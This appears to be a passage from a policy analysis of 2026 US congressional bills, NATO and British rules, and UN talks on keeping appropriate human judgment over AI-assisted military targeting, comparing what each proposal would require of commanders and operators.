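Governments have been trying for several years to write rules more specific than "appropriate care". Specific rules are easier to enforce and make clear what an officer has to do before an attack. The most detailed drafts are bills that members of the US Congress introduced in 2026, after the war with Iran drew attention to AI in targeting.

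### International principles and the British rules

Canada and Portugal lead a working group for the states endorsing the Political Declaration, and this group is the obvious place to define appropriate care. West's paper is the most detailed public text connected with the group, but no endorsing state has to follow it. It is unclear how actively the United States still promotes the Declaration. Publishing the instructions that endorsing states give their commanders would be a sign of progress, since these states have already pledged to release appropriate information about what they have done.

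The Blueprint for Action from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM, 2024) similarly says that relevant personnel should be able to "adequately understand, explain, trace and trust" a system's outputs. Measure G does not mention tracing. In the earlier example of the walled yard, an operator who could trace the label "launcher depot" would discover that it rested partly on a ten-year-old belief about who owned the site. Expecting personnel to explain outputs may be too strict if Wood is right that users mainly need to predict what a system will do. It is also odd to ask people prone to automation bias to trust outputs, unless "adequately" means only as much as the system deserves. The Blueprint only invites states to join it, and it adds that work on responsible AI does not hamper research and development.

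NATO's 2021 principles include a more practical requirement called governability. People must be able to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An operator therefore needs a working control and has to know when to use it. The British defence ministry's 2024 rules on dependable AI, Joint Service Publication 936, require defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI and to assess the ethical risks of their projects. An investigator would then know whom to ask about a badly tested system, but an officer approving a strike would still have to work out what to check.

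### Why Directive 3000.09 misses targeting software

The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 is still the latest confirmed version, although the president has ordered an update. The directive's main gap is that it classifies weapons by whether a person or the weapon selects the target, regardless of what persuaded the person to select it.

Under the directive, an American officer who wants to launch a loitering munition that will search a valley for 30 minutes and strike a radar must use it with appropriate care, and senior officials must normally have reviewed that kind of weapon twice. Another officer might approve 200 missile strikes in a day on buildings that software found, ranked and matched with weapons. The software's mistakes could kill far more people, but the directive's reviews, training certificates and care clause do not apply, because a person selected every target and each missile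 flies where it was sent. That officer must still obey the law of war.

The House Armed Services Committee proposed to close this gap, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The proposal would require the Pentagon to revise the directive to cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about using force. The proposal lists operational planning, target development, recommendations to engage, and weaponeering (matching weapons to targets).

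Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". He said planners used to ask software how to strike a given target, but now ask it what to attack and with which weapons, and then have it build the plan. In conventional planning, specialists from different fields check one another's work. Software may take the same factors into account, but Clark thinks it is almost impossible to understand how it reached its answer. That is too pessimistic about tools that can show which images and reports they used. The point about specialists is stronger, because software that replaces an intelligence analyst and a weapons planner removes two people who might have objected.

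In the House version that Just Security describes, the clause is Section 1524. It would require the revised policy to address human responsibility, audits, testing, training, human intervention and ways of reducing risk, but the House leaves the Pentagon to write the rules on these subjects. The Pentagon could satisfy much of the clause by requiring people to use targeting software with appropriate care. Even that would hold the second officer to the same standard as the first.

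The words "materially influence" could also cover many uses of AI. Using AI to sort satellite images, with an analyst verifying the results, creates much less risk than using it to nominate people as targets. The House clause allows for this difference by requiring the Pentagon to group systems into categories with different constraints. The Pentagon could therefore apply strict rules to software that nominates targets without applying them to every search tool in a headquarters.

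### What the Senate bills would require

In early 2026, the main negotiations over limits on the military use of AI concerned a contract, not a statute. Anthropic, which makes Claude, proposed safeguards for its contract with the Pentagon, which rejected them. When Anthropic objected, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI. In May and June, several senators introduced bills that would put limits into law. The table lists the clauses that matter most to commanders and operators, as Just Security describes them.

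| Bill's sponsor | What it would add to "appropriate care" | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Elissa Slotkin | Before waiving a ban on autonomous killing without appropriate human judgment, show that the system errs no more often than human operators | Which errors count |
| Adam Schiff | Have operators assess whether outputs comply with the law; name an accountable commander; test among realistic numbers of civilians | How thorough the legal assessment must be |
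| Mark Kelly | Ensure that commanders or operators understand the operational context; keep records of targeting decisions | How much they must understand |
| Kirsten Gillibrand | Send uncertain or anomalous outputs for further human review | How uncertain an output must be |
| Chris Coons and Jack Reed | Sort systems by the level of human judgment they need | What a person must do at each level |

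Slotkin's test is the only one with a measurable standard, but it would not apply to every AI system. It is a condition for a waiver, which the Secretary of Defense could grant only in "extraordinary circumstances". The result would also depend on how the Pentagon counted errors. On the town road described earlier, the system missed two of the 20 military vehicles and wrongly flagged 49 of the 980 civilian ones, for 51 errors in 1,000. Suppose that a trained crew misses 15 military vehicles and wrongly flags 40 civilian ones, for 55 errors. The system would pass on total errors, although it endangers nine more civilian vehicles than the crew does. Testers could avoid this by comparing false alarms and misses separately.

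Schiff's bill applies more directly to that road because it would require tests in operational environments with a realistic civilian presence. A program tested only on tanks and empty roads would not meet that requirement. The bill would also require tests of how people and the system work together, whichever procedure the Pentagon used to buy the system. Those tests could reveal that a crew approves almost everything the system recommends.

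Its clause on legal assessment requires more of operators than Article 57, which places the duty to verify on those who plan or decide on an attack. An operator who has to state why a proposed strike is lawful will at least have to look for a reason. But the clause would do little about earlier mistakes, such as a headquarters' wrong decision about who counts as a fighter.

Schiff would also have the military designate a commander accountable for each engagement "or class of engagements". This is a good way to keep the many people involved from each blaming someone else, provided the class is small. A colonel accountable for every strike on vehicles during a month could hardly have considered each one individually.

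Gillibrand's rule on uncertain outputs is easy to apply and would probably catch some mistakes, but it depends on the software giving low confidence scores when it is likely to be wrong. The crane in the yard scored 0.92 as a launcher, so it might never have gone for further review. The rule would also not have helped the school in Minab if the system treated the old label as certain. The threshold is difficult to set too. If half of all proposals go for extra review, reviewers will soon treat it as routine.

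According to Just Security, Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill on the use of force by autonomous weapon systems, comes closest to defining the human's part. It would require commanders or operators to understand the context in which a weapon operates, with the help of training and of features that designers build in for that purpose. This requirement is close to West's definition of appropriate care, which also includes knowledge of the target's surroundings, but it goes further by making designers help.

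The bill by Coons and Reed would exempt some weapons from legal and review requirements if the Secretary of Defense determined that they were "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives and if a person supervised them continuously. Congress would also have to receive notice and not object. The false-alarm figures for the two roads show that a weapon can be safer than the alternatives in one place and much more dangerous in another, so a general finding of safety would be a poor reason to skip a review.

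#### Confirming targets without AI

*美国国会希望限制人工智能在使用致命武器决策中的作用* (2026) describes a US bill that would set a more concrete duty. Commanders would have to confirm any target proposed by AI using information obtained without AI. The rule would last for five years after the bill passed and exempt missile defence. The item, published in Chinese by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, is brief and relays a report by the American outlet Axios, so the bill's exact wording may matter a good deal.

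If the description is accurate, this bill would change a commander's daily work more than any of the others. At the yard, looking at the same image again would no longer be enough if software had processed it. Someone would have to send a drone crew, find a witness or check ownership records. The bill would also stop agreement between two AI systems from counting as confirmation when both had learned from the same faulty data.

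It is hard to decide what counts as information obtained without AI, since software already sorts and enhances much of what analysts see. A strict reading of the rule might exclude most satellite imagery, while a loose one might accept a picture that an AI system picked out and a person then looked at. The rule should also let commanders use software checks, such as comparing old labels with recent images, in addition to the human confirmation.

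### What went into the defence bill

Senators wrote their proposals with the 2027 version of Congress's annual defence authorisation act in mind. The 2026 act had already increased congressional oversight of autonomous weapons and given Congress more insight into the Pentagon's legal analysis, according to Lawfare. LawAI, which analyses AI law and policy, lists a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons among the 2026 act's provisions. These measures may help Congress find out what the Pentagon has approved, but they do not specify how commanders should use it.

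The Senate committee's draft for 2027 goes much further. Liang reports that it largely follows the bill by Coons and Reed, and that the Republican majority accepted this language. The draft also includes substantial parts of Kelly's bill. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes that bill's provision on human authority as a response to the growing military use of AI and autonomous weapons.

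Section 1647 of the draft would cover both autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting. It still relies on "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it partly specifies what that means. A commander or operator would have to understand the operational context and be able to supervise the system, intervene and stop the use of force. The system would need a fail-safe that lets people take manual control, and it would have to give them enough data to monitor it. Training would have to prepare people to question, override or disengage the system's outputs.

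The most valuable requirement for an investigator may be that systems keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. These records could show that a label came from an old database, or that an officer approved a match the software had flagged as doubtful. The draft would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses include mistakes that a careful operator caught, which would otherwise go unrecorded. If a unit reports many wrong target proposals but no wrong strikes, it has probably found a weakness in its software in time to warn others.

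The draft bans autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment and drops Slotkin's waiver. Just Security rightly calls this a stronger prohibition. However, the waiver was conditional on a comparison with trained operators, so dropping the waiver also drops that comparison. The ban has no exceptions, but what it prohibits depends on the meaning of "appropriate".

None of the Senate bills specifies how much time, information and independence an operator needs. A fixed number of minutes would not suit every target, but Congress could require each headquarters to record how many proposals each reviewer handled and how long each decision took. This would take little extra work, because the software already detects when someone opens a proposal and when they approve it. Such records would have made it much easier to establish whether Israeli officers really spent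 20 seconds on each name.

The House version is less prescriptive. Besides ordering an update to the directive, it would set up a programme for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems. It would also have the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group write doctrine on unmanned autonomous systems, with no specific safeguards beyond compliance with safety and legal requirements. The difference between the chambers affects how long the rules would last, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive but only Congress can change duties set in statute.

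*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, while the Senate had only its committee's version. A later text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December and refers to a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a compromise between the chambers. Its part on research and testing includes a repository for test and evaluation, autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels, and a section on the availability of the operational testers' annual reports. Those reports are useful to outsiders, as the one on Patriot training showed.

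The clauses on human judgment described above come from the earlier versions, and negotiators can change or drop any of them. They will bind commanders only if they are in the text that Congress passes and the president signs.

### The case for speed and the cuts to civilian protection

The Trump administration wants the armed forces to adopt AI faster. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on the president's June memorandum, and Lawfare notes the Pentagon's aim of becoming an "AI-first" fighting force. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that in October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the civilian heads of the armed services discussed a new Autonomous Warfare Command, with a component in each service. Many in Congress also want faster adoption.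 The same Senate draft that requires human judgment urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, and recommends such a command to develop doctrine and joint training.

American commanders say AI lets them act more quickly and decisively, which can save their own troops and sometimes civilians the enemy threatens. William Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, thinks AI for planning missions and targets "begs for legislative oversight", but worries that controls could cause missed opportunities. He expects the hardest part will be loosening restrictions in time as the technology improves. This is a reasonable concern about rules tied to the weaknesses of today's software. It is a reason to have such rules expire, like the five-year requirement to confirm targets without AI, or apply only until tests show that a system meets a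 standard. It is a much weaker objection to keeping records or training people to override a system, which will be useful however good the software becomes.

A new command could make care more consistent if it gave every service the same training and shared reports of mistakes. But it could also start promoting the weapons it exists to use, so much depends on whether anyone outside the command has the staff to test those weapons. The Senate draft would give that job to the Pentagon's operational testing office, which would have to ensure that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

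The Pentagon's programmes for preventing civilian harm have also shrunk. From 2021 it developed procedures to help commanders understand where civilians are, reduce the danger to them, and investigate and learn from strikes that kill them. These policies remain formally in force, but Just Security reports that resources for them, including for assessing civilian harm and reviewing operations afterwards, have fallen drastically since early 2025. Over the same period the pace of strikes rose. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, counted 17,000 targets in 40 days of American and Israeli strikes on Iran and called the pace "near unprecedented".

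These cuts make appropriate care harder to practise, whatever the rules require. A commander who wants to know how often a program mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones needs someone to examine past strikes. None of the Senate bills systematically requires a pre-deployment assessment of the harm an AI system may cause to civilians, or a review of strikes in which AI contributed to civilian deaths. Kelly's bill would protect the Pentagon's civilian-harm office by writing it into law, but does not connect the office's work to AI. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed that lawmakers ask defence officials how they use AI for targeting and what safeguards protect civilians.

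### Resolutions and treaty talks at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly addressed military AI in general in December 2024, with resolution 79/239. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to these systems throughout their life cycle and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. The ICRC's warning that training data lose their value once a conflict begins comes from its submission to that consultation. Resolution 80/58 continued the discussion a year later. Neither resolution binds states or gives commanders a new step to take before an attack.

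The talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could produce binding duties, but they cover only autonomous weapons. The wording the chair supported in April 2026, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", the term campaigners prefer. "Control" could add to a commander's duty if it meant being able to limit where and for how long a weapon operates, or to call it back. Without such a definition, the wording is about as flexible as "appropriate care", because someone still has to decide what the context requires.

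The United States and Russia were among the states that blocked a mandate for a binding treaty in November. Russia has long argued that existing IHL is sufficient. The United States objected in 2018 that no single level of human involvement suits every weapon. That is a fair argument against requiring a person to approve every shot, but a weaker one against limits on time and area, which Directive 3000.09 already contains. The disagreement over those limits seems to be mostly about whether to accept them as a legal obligation.

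Even if the talks produce a strict treaty, it would apply to an officer who uses a loitering munition but not to one who approves 200 strikes proposed by software.
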